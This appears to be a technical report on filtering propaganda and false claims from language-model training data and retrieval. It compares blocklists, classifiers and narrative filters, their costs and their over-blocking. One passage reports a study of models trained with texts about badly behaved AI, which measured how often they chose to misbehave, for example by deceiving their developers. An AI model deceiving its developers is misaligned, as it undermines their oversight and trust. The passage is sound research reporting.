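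Removing only the unwanted part of a document preserves more of the wanted text. If 100 words of a 2,000-word page are unwanted, dropping the page loses 1,900 wanted words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn from such short passages, so a document filter has to remove a lot of harmless text to catch them all. *DETER* (2026) describes first dropping whole documents and then removing medical passages from those that remain. Both studies used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *DETER* covers models of up to about a billion parameters, and its classifier's mistakes still remove useful text on related subjects.

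#### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing when the prompt left out the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

A model could still use a false news story that appears in a search result, even if its developer removed the story from the training data, so the developer also needs a filter for retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful when a company controls access to its model, because the company could give only trusted users a database of the information it filtered out.

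### Why propaganda is harder to recognise

The biology filter had an easy target in one respect. Few people write about polyomaviruses or siderophore metabolism unless they are discussing biology, so a few thousand terms can narrow 410 million documents down to 35 million. A false news report uses the same words as a true one:

> Norland's agriculture ministry sold a tenth of the national grain reserve in March, according to two officials.

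> Norland's agriculture ministry sold all of the national grain reserve in March, according to two officials.

The wording doesn't show which sentence is true. A classifier would need information about what happened in Norland, and its training examples can't contain that information if the event is recent.

Developers could label the examples by source instead. Jin and colleagues did this for pornography, drawing 100,000 samples from a list of adult sites and another 100,000 non-pornographic samples. They then checked the labels, which left 60,000 samples in total. The method suits pornography because most pages on adult sites are pornographic. But a classifier trained on pages from RT and the BBC could learn that RT writes more about Ukraine, or that its articles end with a particular line. It would then remove other people's articles on the same subjects, as *TildeOpen LLM*'s topic filter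 probably does, and keep RT's false reports if someone had rewritten them in a different style.

Propaganda has some vocabulary of its own. *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (2023) found that pro-Kremlin texts look relatively neutral but use altered terms for important geopolitical ideas. Russia's official name for its invasion of Ukraine, "special military operation", is one example. A filter could look for such terms, but it would also catch independent reporters and fact-checkers who quote them, and propagandists writing for foreign readers can avoid them.

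Classifiers for propaganda also tend to do worse on material unlike their training examples. Eldifrawi and colleagues compared two models on three collections of labelled texts, using a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Classifier trained on the first collection | Llama 3.3 70B, without special training |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (Proppy) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
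| News articles (PTC) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Memes | 0.62 | 0.84 |

A developer who tested the trained classifier only on the first collection would expect far better results than it gives elsewhere. The general model is more consistent, but it costs much more to run. All three collections label persuasive techniques or propaganda, which is different from labelling false claims. An accurate newspaper editorial may use loaded language, and an invented report may use none.

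Even a filter that found all the propaganda might not have the same effect as the biology filter. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. They tested smaller models that other researchers had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was more likely than the unfiltered model to give harmful answers when the prompt contained examples of them.

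A specific false story resembles precise knowledge, while a favourable view of a government is closer to a general tendency. In experiments by Waight and colleagues, even ordinary Chinese web text made a model's answers somewhat more favourable to the government, which fits this distinction. But O'Brien and colleagues did not test political views, so applying their explanation to propaganda is a guess.

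Content filters also have opponents, because people can write harmful training data specifically to pass them.

### Judging a source by its articles

A larger sample of articles from a site may reveal more about the site's credibility than a single article does. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested this on 25,141 English articles from 300 domains. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 100 of the domains as low in credibility, 100 as medium and 100 as high.

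Their system never received the domain's name. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each article's facts were right, whether its text was propaganda, whether it was politically biased and whether its title was deceptive. The system then added up the results for each domain, giving recent articles more weight, and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no rules) assigned the domain one of the three ratings.

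The ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's for 88% of the domains, or 83% without the extra weight for recent articles. In a separate test on 60 domains whose articles had all appeared after Llama's release, the system rated 55 (92%) correctly, which suggests it did not depend on memorized information about the sites. GPT-5.5 scored 59% on the full set, even though its prompt included the domain name. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.5 was given at most five articles per domain.

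These results do not show how well text alone reveals a source's reliability, because the system checked facts by searching Google and comparing each article with the results. Eldifrawi and colleagues did not report a version without the search. The share of articles that passed this check was the most important factor in the decision tree, with 57% of the total importance. The share without propaganda, which Llama judged from the text, came second with 29%. In a data void, the search might return other copies of the same false story, and the system would then count the story as true.

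#### How much articles from one site vary

The system can misrate a site when it has only a few of its articles. The dataset had only one article from Fox News, which the system judged to be factual and unbiased, so it rated the whole site as highly credible. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site's credibility low. For act.tv, the dataset had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The 2025 article carried 71% of the weight, and one wrong judgement about it raised the site's rating from medium to high. In the test examined in detail, the system made no mistakes on domains with eight or more articles.

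Reliable sites can also have articles that fail the check. Of 18 articles from CBS Sports, the system judged 16 factual, one mixed and one misleading. The one judged misleading was about a proposed change to the kickoff rule in American football, so that judgement may well be wrong. On Medium, where anyone can publish, the system judged one article neutral and three biased. Eldifrawi and colleagues give such breakdowns for only a few domains, so their results don't show how much a typical site varies.

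Averaging over many articles helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of articles and its mistakes are independent. A majority vote over nine articles of the same kind would be right 98% of the time, but a filter that removes individual documents would still be wrong about one in five. The method is therefore more promising for choosing new domains to blocklist than for filtering individual documents. It could assess a site that has published at least eight articles but is too new to have the sharing history that the method of Keßler and colleagues needs.

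### Computing cost

A content filter has to read at least part of every document, while an address lookup does not. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on whether the filter uses a language model and how large that model is.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filters added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. More than two thirds of that was used to prepare the classifier, mostly by having Llama write and label examples, and a developer could reuse the classifier for later models. Running it added about 0.25% to the training computation. The table compares the computing used by these filters with that of other methods for the same data. The last two rows are rough calculations that assume all documents have the same average length and that the largest model processes only the main phase's 500 billion tokens.

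| Method | Computing, as a share of training the model |
|---|---|
| Address lookup | Negligible |
| Keyword list | Negligible |
| Small classifier, on documents flagged by keywords | 0.25% |
| Small classifier, on every document | About 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading every document four times | About 900% |

The last row covers the four judgements in the credibility study, but not its Google searches. Checking a whole training dataset that way would take about nine times as much computing as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Checking a sample of articles from each suspicious domain would take much less.

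Counting operations can understate how much chip time filtering takes. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. Training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours, so filtering took about 18% as much chip time. That is more than the operation counts suggest, probably because filtering used the chips less efficiently.

Near-duplicate matching needs no language model. If each of the 128 numbers in a signature takes four bytes, the signatures for CheckFirst's 15 million Pravda articles take up less than 8 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The software still has to compute a signature for every document in the dataset.

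Developers can save a lot of compute by first running the filters that need the least of it. In *Olmo 3*, a classifier that ran after the early filters and deduplication would process 26 times fewer documents than one that ran before them.

For retrieval, speed matters more than the total amount of computing. The developer of an adult-content filter for Marginalia Search, a search engine, needed it to run very fast on ordinary processors. This ruled out transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, so he wrote a much simpler neural network from scratch. A chatbot developer who filters only the ten pages a search returns could use a larger classifier, but the user has to wait while it runs.

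## Filtering by claim or narrative

A narrative filter looks for a claim instead of particular sites or words, so it can catch translations and retellings that both source blocklists and near-duplicate matching miss. It has to find texts about the claim and then identify which of them assert it. Software finds the texts quite reliably, but it often misclassifies texts that correct a false claim as texts that assert it.

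### Grouping texts by meaning

Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023), in *Specious Sites*, describe a system that follows stories across unreliable news sites. It splits each article into passages of up to 100 words, since one article may cover several stories. A language model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, which the system measures with cosine similarity:

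cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.

An algorithm then compares each passage with the average vector of every existing group. If the closest group is similar enough, the algorithm adds the passage to it. Otherwise, it starts a new group with that passage. Nobody has to specify the number of stories in advance, and the system can add each day's articles to existing groups.

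The table applies this to the invented story about Norland's grain reserve. The similarity scores are also invented, and the threshold for joining the group is 0.60.

| Text | Similarity to the original | Joins the group | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repost of the original sentence | 1.00 | yes | asserts |
| "Officials in Norland quietly sold off emergency grain stocks to fund an arms deal" | 0.85 | yes | asserts |
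| "Le gouvernement du Norland a vendu en secret la réserve nationale de céréales pour acheter des armes" | 0.82 | yes | asserts |
| "Norland has not sold its national grain reserve to buy weapons, auditors confirmed" | 0.80 | yes | denies |
| "Norland's farmers harvested less grain than last year" | 0.35 | no | – |

The filter groups the paraphrase and the translation with the original, although neither shares five consecutive words with it. It also groups the correction with them, because the correction mentions the same country, grain and weapons, and a single "not" usually changes the vector only a little. Unless a separate step, stance detection, checks whether each text supports or rejects the claim, the filter deletes the correction along with the falsehood.

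Hanley and colleagues give a real example of two passages that just reach their threshold. One reports that the FBI's search of Donald Trump's home was part of an investigation into classified records. The other calls the search a pretext to "terrorize Joe Biden's chief political rival". The system correctly groups them because they are about the same event, but a developer might well want to keep one and drop the other.

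### How well the grouping works

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) extended the method to sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable or mixed, and added stance detection.

| | 2023 system | 2025 system |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–October 2022 | January 2022–June 2023 |
| Sites | 1,334, all unreliable | 2,061 reliable, 1,012 mixed, 1,003 unreliable |
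| Articles | 1.9 million | 29.0 million |
| Passages | 25 million | 428 million |
| Stories found | 52,036 | 146,212 |
| Passages that belonged in their group | 98.9% | 99.3% |

The last row comes from checks of 30 groups per system. It shows how rarely a wrong passage gets into a group, but not how many passages on the same story are left out of it. On a public collection of article pairs, where missed matches also lower the score, the best scores were 0.81 and 0.79 out of 1.

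Some choices that suit research would weaken a filter. Both systems drop any group in which one site supplies at least half of the passages, and the 2023 system also drops groups with fewer than 25 articles. These rules remove author biographies and spam, but they also remove false stories that have only just appeared. Both systems cover only English, so they would miss the French version of the Norland story. Hanley and colleagues report that they lacked an accurate stance model for many languages, which is a serious gap for a filter meant to catch the Pravda network's output in 47 languages.

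The computation required is another obstacle. Grouping the 428 million passages took the equivalent of 12 days on one NVIDIA A100 chip, and judging stance took another 15. *Olmo 3* had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, about 330 times as many as the 2025 system processed. At the same rate, with documents of similar length, the two steps would take about 9,000 days on one chip. A filter with a fixed list of false claims could skip the grouping, compare each passage with the list, and check stance only in passages that match.

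### Telling corrections from falsehoods

The stance model in the 2025 system classifies a passage as for, against or neutral towards a person or thing, such as Ukraine or Pfizer. It scored 0.78 out of 1 on subjects absent from its training data and 0.85 in a separate test on news.

A filter has to detect an article's stance towards a claim, which can be quite different from its stance towards the claim's subject. An article may attack Norland's government for its farm policy and still deny that the government sold the grain. The 2025 system also seems to count quoting a view as holding it. It identified Science-Based Medicine as the reliable site most influenced by anti-vaccine articles, but that site often quotes anti-vaccine claims and argues against them.

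The 2023 system includes a classifier that comes closer to what filtering requires. It compares a claim in a passage from an unreliable site with a passage from a fact-check, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It was right 90.7% of the time on a standard test, and when the researchers checked 100 of the refutations it had found, 94 were correct. But professional fact-checkers state their verdicts plainly, which makes their articles easier to classify than a sarcastic blog post.

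In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had models label false social media posts, and replies correcting them, as misinformation or not. The replies often repeated words from the false posts.

| Model | Corrections labelled misinformation | Misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Older fake news classifier | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1% | 13.9% |
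| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

Prompts that explained the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it reduced the errors. Current models probably do better than GPT-4 did, but running one over billions of documents is expensive. A developer who uses a small classifier instead could get results closer to those in the top row.

A filter with such error rates can make a false claim more dominant. Let *m* be the share of false pages that the filter misses and *d* the share of corrections that it deletes. The filter lowers the ratio of false pages to corrections only if *m* is smaller than 1 − *d*, or in other words if:

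*m* + *d* < 1

For GPT-4, the sum is 0.18. For the older classifier, it is 1.03. Suppose 1,000 pages make a false claim and 200 correct it:

| Filter | False pages left | Corrections left | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| With GPT-4's error rates | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| With the older classifier's error rates | 51 | 4 | 92% |

The older classifier removes 95% of the false pages, but almost all the remaining pages on the subject are false. Tests of a narrative filter therefore need a set of corrections as well as a set of falsehoods, to measure how many corrections the filter removes.

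Keeping everything that looks like a correction is also unsafe. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2022) analysed ten pro-Russian sites in *Happenstance*, including waronfakes.com, which presents propaganda as fact-checking and claims to have refuted reports of Russian war crimes in Bucha. Stance detection can recognise that these articles reject a claim, but someone still has to know that the claim is true. A source blocklist helps here because the filter can keep refutations only if they come from unlisted sites.

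### Which sites start stories

Hanley and colleagues also estimated which sites pick up stories from which others. Reliable sites supplied 60% of the stories that other reliable sites picked up, 43% of those on mixed sites and 32% of those on unreliable ones. Unreliable sites supplied far less, except on certain subjects:

| Stories | Share that reliable sites got from unreliable ones | Mixed sites | Unreliable sites |
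|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 13% | 27% |
| Mainly on unreliable sites | 44% | 53% | 75% |
| Against Ukraine | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Against vaccines | 51% | 66% | 81% |

These figures are estimates based on the order of publication, not observed copying. The algorithm assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site in the dataset, and the average delay was 38 days. Two newspapers that covered the same press conference could look like a source and its copier. The figures in the second row are high partly because the researchers chose the stories on which unreliable sites had published the most articles.

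Still, the overall pattern is plausible. Of the stories, 62.5% appeared on both reliable and unreliable sites, so blocking the unreliable sites would leave most of these events covered, while a narrative filter that ignored stance would delete good reporting on the same events. The three most influential sites for stories against Ukraine were RT, Sputnik and News-Front, which are all easy to put on a blocklist. But a stance against Ukraine is a poor sign of propaganda, because the system also ranked *The Moscow Times*, an independent newspaper, among the influential sources of such articles.

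Other sources are harder to block. When reliable sites picked up stories that circulated mainly on unreliable ones, their most common source was the *Daily Mail*, with 14%. Media Bias/Fact Check rates its factual reporting low, but it is a large newspaper that also publishes plenty of ordinary news. Hanley and colleagues also found that some obscure sites start stories that spread widely. Among unreliable sites, a site's popularity correlated only weakly (0.23) with how widely its stories spread. They counted a site as starting a story if it published on the first day the story appeared in their data, so some of these sites may only have been quick to repeat it. Still, a compiler who adds sites to a blocklist in order of popularity could miss important ones.

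Tracking stories can also reveal sites for a blocklist. The 2025 system looked for groups of sites that carried the same stories and found 338 apparent local news sites, with names such as southindynews.com, that all belonged to one company, Metric Media. Another model used a site's stances to predict whether it was unreliable. It was 86% accurate, compared with 75% if no site were labeled unreliable. Blocking sites based on this prediction is risky because the unreliable sites leaned politically right, so the model may partly be detecting political opinion.

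### True reports that support false stories

Unreliable sites often base their stories on real reporting. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 popular stories from junk news sites and found that nearly all of them distorted or exaggerated reporting by more established outlets. A source blocklist easily separates the two versions, but they may be harder to separate with a narrative filter because they share most of their facts.

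The problem is harder when someone uses the original report to mislead. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues analysed about 420,000 links that some 450,000 American Twitter users shared between 2018 and 2021. They compared mainstream articles that users disproportionately shared alongside fake news with a control group of articles from the same outlets. Software reduced every text to statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". The articles shared alongside fake news contained on average 0.94 statements that also appeared in known false claims or repeatedly in fake news, compared with 0.58 in the control group. After adjusting for the politics of each article's audience, their odds of containing such a statement were about 1.24 times those of the control group.

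One example is a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but vaccinated people can make up most deaths even when a vaccine works well. If 90% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%, vaccinated people account for 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 units of risk and unvaccinated people for 0.1, so about 64% of deaths are among the vaccinated.

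MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. The researchers used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links widely viewed on Facebook early in the vaccine rollout.

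Content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, and low-credibility domains received 5.1%. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical content reduced vaccination intentions an estimated 46 times as much as flagged content, because far more people saw it. One headline from a well-regarded outlet, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million views. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates unflagged content with a similar case, a factual article about a healthy young person's death.

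Neither a source blocklist nor a list of false claims would remove these articles, and they should stay in training data. The article about the doctor acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, and a model that trains on the full text gets that context, whereas Facebook users mostly see only the headline. The 54.9 million views also don't mean that a dataset contains 54.9 million copies. The risk is greater in retrieval if a search tool gives the model only headlines and short extracts, so fetching the whole page is a better remedy than blocking it. However, neither study tested language models.

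### Who decides which claims are false

A narrative filter needs a catalogue of false claims, so it misses any that nobody has catalogued. Hanley and colleagues measured how long stories had circulated on unreliable sites before fact-checkers refuted them. The median was 49 days for Reuters, 55 for PolitiFact and 83 for AP News. By then, the median story had appeared in only 3 to 15 articles, so the fact-checks, though often late, may still have been useful. These figures leave out stories that nobody fact-checked.

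As with a blocklist, this delay matters most in retrieval. Looking for sudden growth can reveal new stories sooner, but a person still has to judge them. The three that grew fastest in the last week of the 2023 study were all real events: the attack on Nancy Pelosi's husband, the deadly crowd crush in Seoul and Elon Musk carrying a sink into Twitter's headquarters.

The compilers also have to decide how broad each entry should be. Sadeghi describes a Russian campaign alleging that Ukraine's president used stolen Western aid to buy a casino hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht, among other things. If each purchase has its own entry, the filter misses the next invented one. An entry for "Ukrainian officials steal aid" would cover them all, but it would also block real investigations into corruption.

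Automatic cataloguing makes this worse. One of the most common statements that Goel and colleagues extracted from misinformation was "russian hack dnc", meaning that Russians hacked the Democratic National Committee. American investigators had established that this was true, but fake news sites mentioned it often, partly to deny it. Goel and colleagues call such statements only "potentially misleading", and a developer who used them to decide what to delete would remove accurate reports.

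Some popular narratives can't be true or false in the ordinary sense. In the last week of the 2025 study, the anti-Ukraine story that gained most on unreliable sites was an interview in which a retired American colonel called the war unwinnable for Ukraine and its president a puppet. Using a catalogue that includes such opinions means filtering political views. It is safer to limit deletion to specific factual claims, such as the claim that Norland sold its grain, and to record the evidence and date for each entry so that others can challenge it. Outsiders can't easily challenge entries in NewsGuard's database because it is proprietary.

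### Deleting a text or adding a correction

When a text matches a false claim, a developer can delete the text or keep it and supply a correction. NewsGuard did both in a December 2025 test that combined source ratings with claim data. The system used the ratings to exclude unreliable publishers. If the prompt or the answer matched a claim in the database, the system also gave the model NewsGuard's debunk of that claim.

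Either step alone might explain why the system repeated no false claims. Once the Pravda pages were removed, the model might have answered that it had found no reliable evidence, as it did in some cases. It might also have rejected the claim because of the debunk, even if the Pravda pages had stayed. NewsGuard compared its system with ten commercial chatbots rather than with the same model without the two datasets, so the model itself could account for part of the difference. The test was also small, and zero failures in 30 independent answers would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

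In retrieval, however, mistakes do less harm when the filter adds a correction than when it deletes a page. If it wrongly matches a newspaper's fact-check, the model gets a second correction instead of losing the first. A developer can therefore use a lower similarity threshold for adding corrections than for deleting pages. Adding corrections also helps with data voids, where deletion may leave the model with nothing. But it only works if a correction exists, and it gives whoever wrote that correction a great deal of influence over the answer.

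For training data, the closest comparison of the two approaches concerns stories about AI rather than false news. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant could act as its developers wished or misbehave, for example by deceiving them.

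| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios that the added texts covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% of texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| About 1% of texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |

The filter flagged 9.3% of the data, but adding about 1% new text had a much larger effect than filtering. Doing both worked about as well as only adding text. Adding the text only in the last tenth of training kept most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without restarting training.

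Adding texts may work differently for false news, because these scenarios test how a model expects an AI assistant to behave, whereas a false story is about what happened. The additions also averaged about 2,800 texts for each scenario they covered. NewsGuard counts 207 false claims on the Pravda network, so matching that average would take roughly 580,000 texts, all of which would have to be accurate.

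Deleting false pages can greatly reduce the number of corrections needed. The earlier example of a data void had 40,000 false pages and 100 correct ones. If the proportion of false pages is what matters, a developer who wants to lower it to 10% without deleting anything has to add 359,900 correct pages. If a filter first removes 99% of the false pages, the developer has to add only 3,500.

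## Measuring over-blocking and comparing the three methods

A blocklist with very few mistakes can still remove a lot of wanted text, because some websites have thousands of times as many pages as others. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested a list of about 4.6 million mostly adult sites from UT1 on 832 million web pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They found fewer than 100 domains that did not belong on the list, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites, but these domains supplied a large part of the matched pages.

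Penedo and colleagues don't give the size of that part, but a minimum can be calculated from their method. They checked by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages. If 90 of those entries were harmless, they matched at least 360,000 pages in total. This means 0.002% of the list's entries accounted for at least 6% of the pages it would have removed. The largest entry matched 79,000 pages, so the true share could be several times higher.

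The check took little work because at most 1,510 entries (6.04 million / 4,000), or 0.03% of the list, can have matched more than 4,000 pages each. Any developer can do the same by running a list on a sample of the data, sorting its entries by the number of pages they match, and checking those with the most matches first. This method would miss a wrongly listed local newspaper with 300 pages, so it helps the dataset more than it helps small publishers.

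Counting wrongly blocked domains instead of wrongly blocked pages can hide nearly all of the over-blocking. Suppose a blocklist has 1,000 domains, of which 990 are propaganda sites with 100 pages each and 10 are blogging platforms with 50,000 pages each, listed by mistake. Only 1% of the entries are wrong, but they account for 500,000 of the 599,000 removed pages, or 83%.

### Lists that include harmless sites

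Some developers knowingly accept wrong entries in their blocklists. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, suspected that UT1 covered Japanese sites poorly, so they also blocked any host where more than 0.1% of pages named a dating site or more than 0.5% contained an expression they had banned. They acknowledged that their blocklist included many harmless sites, but preferred this to missing harmful text.

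These thresholds make small sites easy to block. A single page with a banned expression is enough to block a host with fewer than 200 pages, and a single mention of a dating site is enough to block one with fewer than 1,000. By the break-even rule for blocking a host, a 0.5% threshold makes sense only if one unwanted page does as much harm as losing 199 wanted ones.

The host list removed 12.4 million of 185.8 million pages, or 6.7%, but 11.5% of the text, because the removed pages were about 80% longer than the rest. Some of this loss was deliberate, since the list also excluded Wikipedia, which the researchers planned to add from another copy, and 5ch, a large message board. Okazaki and colleagues don't report how many pages each rule removed, so readers can't calculate the over-blocking from their totals.

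The Dutch providers' list for the EU's ban on Russian outlets included some sites by mistake because NLconnect merged the regulators' lists without checking the domains. According to TorrentFreak's *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires*, the list included the social networks ShareChat, Weibo (from China) and Koo (from India), a portal for online radio stations, and several pirate television services. The three social networks made up 0.4% of the 796 entries. Weibo alone has hundreds of millions of daily users, so it probably has more pages than all the Russian outlets on the list combined.

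### Whose text filters remove

Word lists cause similar losses across the whole web. C4, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, excludes every document containing any word from a list originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

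The remaining 69% were not all mistakes, because the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene text. The researchers read a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the exclusions in that small sample therefore fitted the list's purpose.

The list affected some varieties of English much more than others. It excluded 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned these labels, and it may misjudge web pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that nearly 15% of the African American Language documents in the unfiltered version of C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. In the filtered version, annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features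 of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some of the African American English documents that the list excluded were therefore probably song lyrics or imitation, so the 42% figure doesn't measure how much ordinary writing the list removed.

Newer filters have a similar tendency. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them scored African American Language lower on average than White-aligned English, which makes them more likely to remove it. The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the gap.

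*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares seven filters by the people named in the text each filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier identified about 128,000 mentions of people in each of five samples from Common Crawl. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

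| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

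The word list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed so little that women's share hardly changed. The two quality filters removed far more text and raised women's share. A developer who audits only the safety filters could therefore wrongly conclude that filtering as a whole lowered women's share.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which two linguistics students judged 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what four training-data filters flagged. This figure doesn't apply to ordinary removals, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

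The audit also reports that, among sentences that triggered at least one of the four filters, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures don't measure how often the list flags mentions of each group in ordinary web text.

#### Losses of technical text

Rules written for ordinary prose can also remove specialist text. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a common rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters discarded pages with mathematical formulas. The team relaxed or dropped eight such rules and exempted mathematics, science and code from them. The original rules would have kept 32.6% of 39.1 billion documents, while the new ones kept 87.3%.

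The difference doesn't show how much good text the old rules lost, because a later quality model removed another 11 billion documents. By *CuraWeb*'s figures, about 10% of the documents the new rules removed should have been kept, and the rules removed 5–10% of the high-quality documents in a test sample. The pipeline's URL blocklist had earlier removed 2.3 billion documents, but the paper reports no error rate for those removals.

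### How removing sources changes what is left

Removing some sources gives the remaining ones more weight. Publishers that block AI crawlers have the same effect as an unintended blocklist, and the better news outlets block them most often. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets for rules against GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

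| Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for factual reporting | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |

Suppose 90 high-rated outlets and 10 low-rated ones each have the same number of pages, and the crawler obeys their rules. It can collect text from about 40 of the high-rated outlets and nearly all of the low-rated ones, so the low-rated share of pages rises from 10% to 19%. A source blocklist would have to remove 54% of the remaining low-rated pages to restore the original share.

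Real datasets have changed in the same direction. In FineWeb, the share of text from sites whose audiences lean heavily towards one American party rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, a relative increase of 12%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report increases of 54.6% for left-leaning sites and 43.5% for right-leaning ones over a somewhat different period, so the direction is more certain than the size. They do not claim that crawler restrictions caused the change, and a site with a partisan audience isn't necessarily unreliable.

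Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, came from domains that now block Common Crawl's crawler. Despite such losses, the share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. An overall score can improve while reliable reporting on a particular subject becomes scarcer, so it makes sense to compare the sources on each sensitive subject before and after filtering.

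### A test for any of the three filters

A developer can test all three methods with the same procedure:

1. **Save the removed pages.** Run each filter separately on the same data and record which rule or entry removed each page. Leave out deliberate exclusions, such as Wikipedia in the Japanese corpus.
2. **Sample removed and kept pages separately.** The removed pages show over-blocking, and the kept ones show what the filter missed. One random sample of the whole dataset would contain hardly any removed pages.
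3. **Label the pages blind.** Hide the address, site name, logo and byline, and mix removed and kept pages together. Give the labellers a written definition of "unwanted" and the established facts about each disputed claim.
4. **Weight the results by pages.** Suppose ten large sites supply 80,000 removed pages and 990 small ones supply 20,000. In samples of 200 pages from each group, 120 from the large sites and 10 from the small ones are wanted. Simply adding the samples gives 130 of 400, or 32.5%. The weighted estimate is 60% of 80,000 plus 5% of 20,000, which is 49,000 pages, or 49%.
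5. **Repeat the test in each language.** An average across languages would hide losses like those in Uyghur, where blocking government-controlled outlets removes far more of the text than it does in English.
6. **Plant known copies.** Put articles from listed sites into a test copy of the dataset under unlisted addresses. Include exact copies, edited versions, translations and retellings, as well as corrections that the filter should keep. Then run the whole pipeline.

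Labellers will disagree even with good instructions. The two students in the 2026 audit agreed on 85% of their judgements. Their score for agreement beyond chance was 0.46, where 1 is perfect. This implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because both chose to keep most sentences. A third person should settle disagreements before anyone calculates an error rate.

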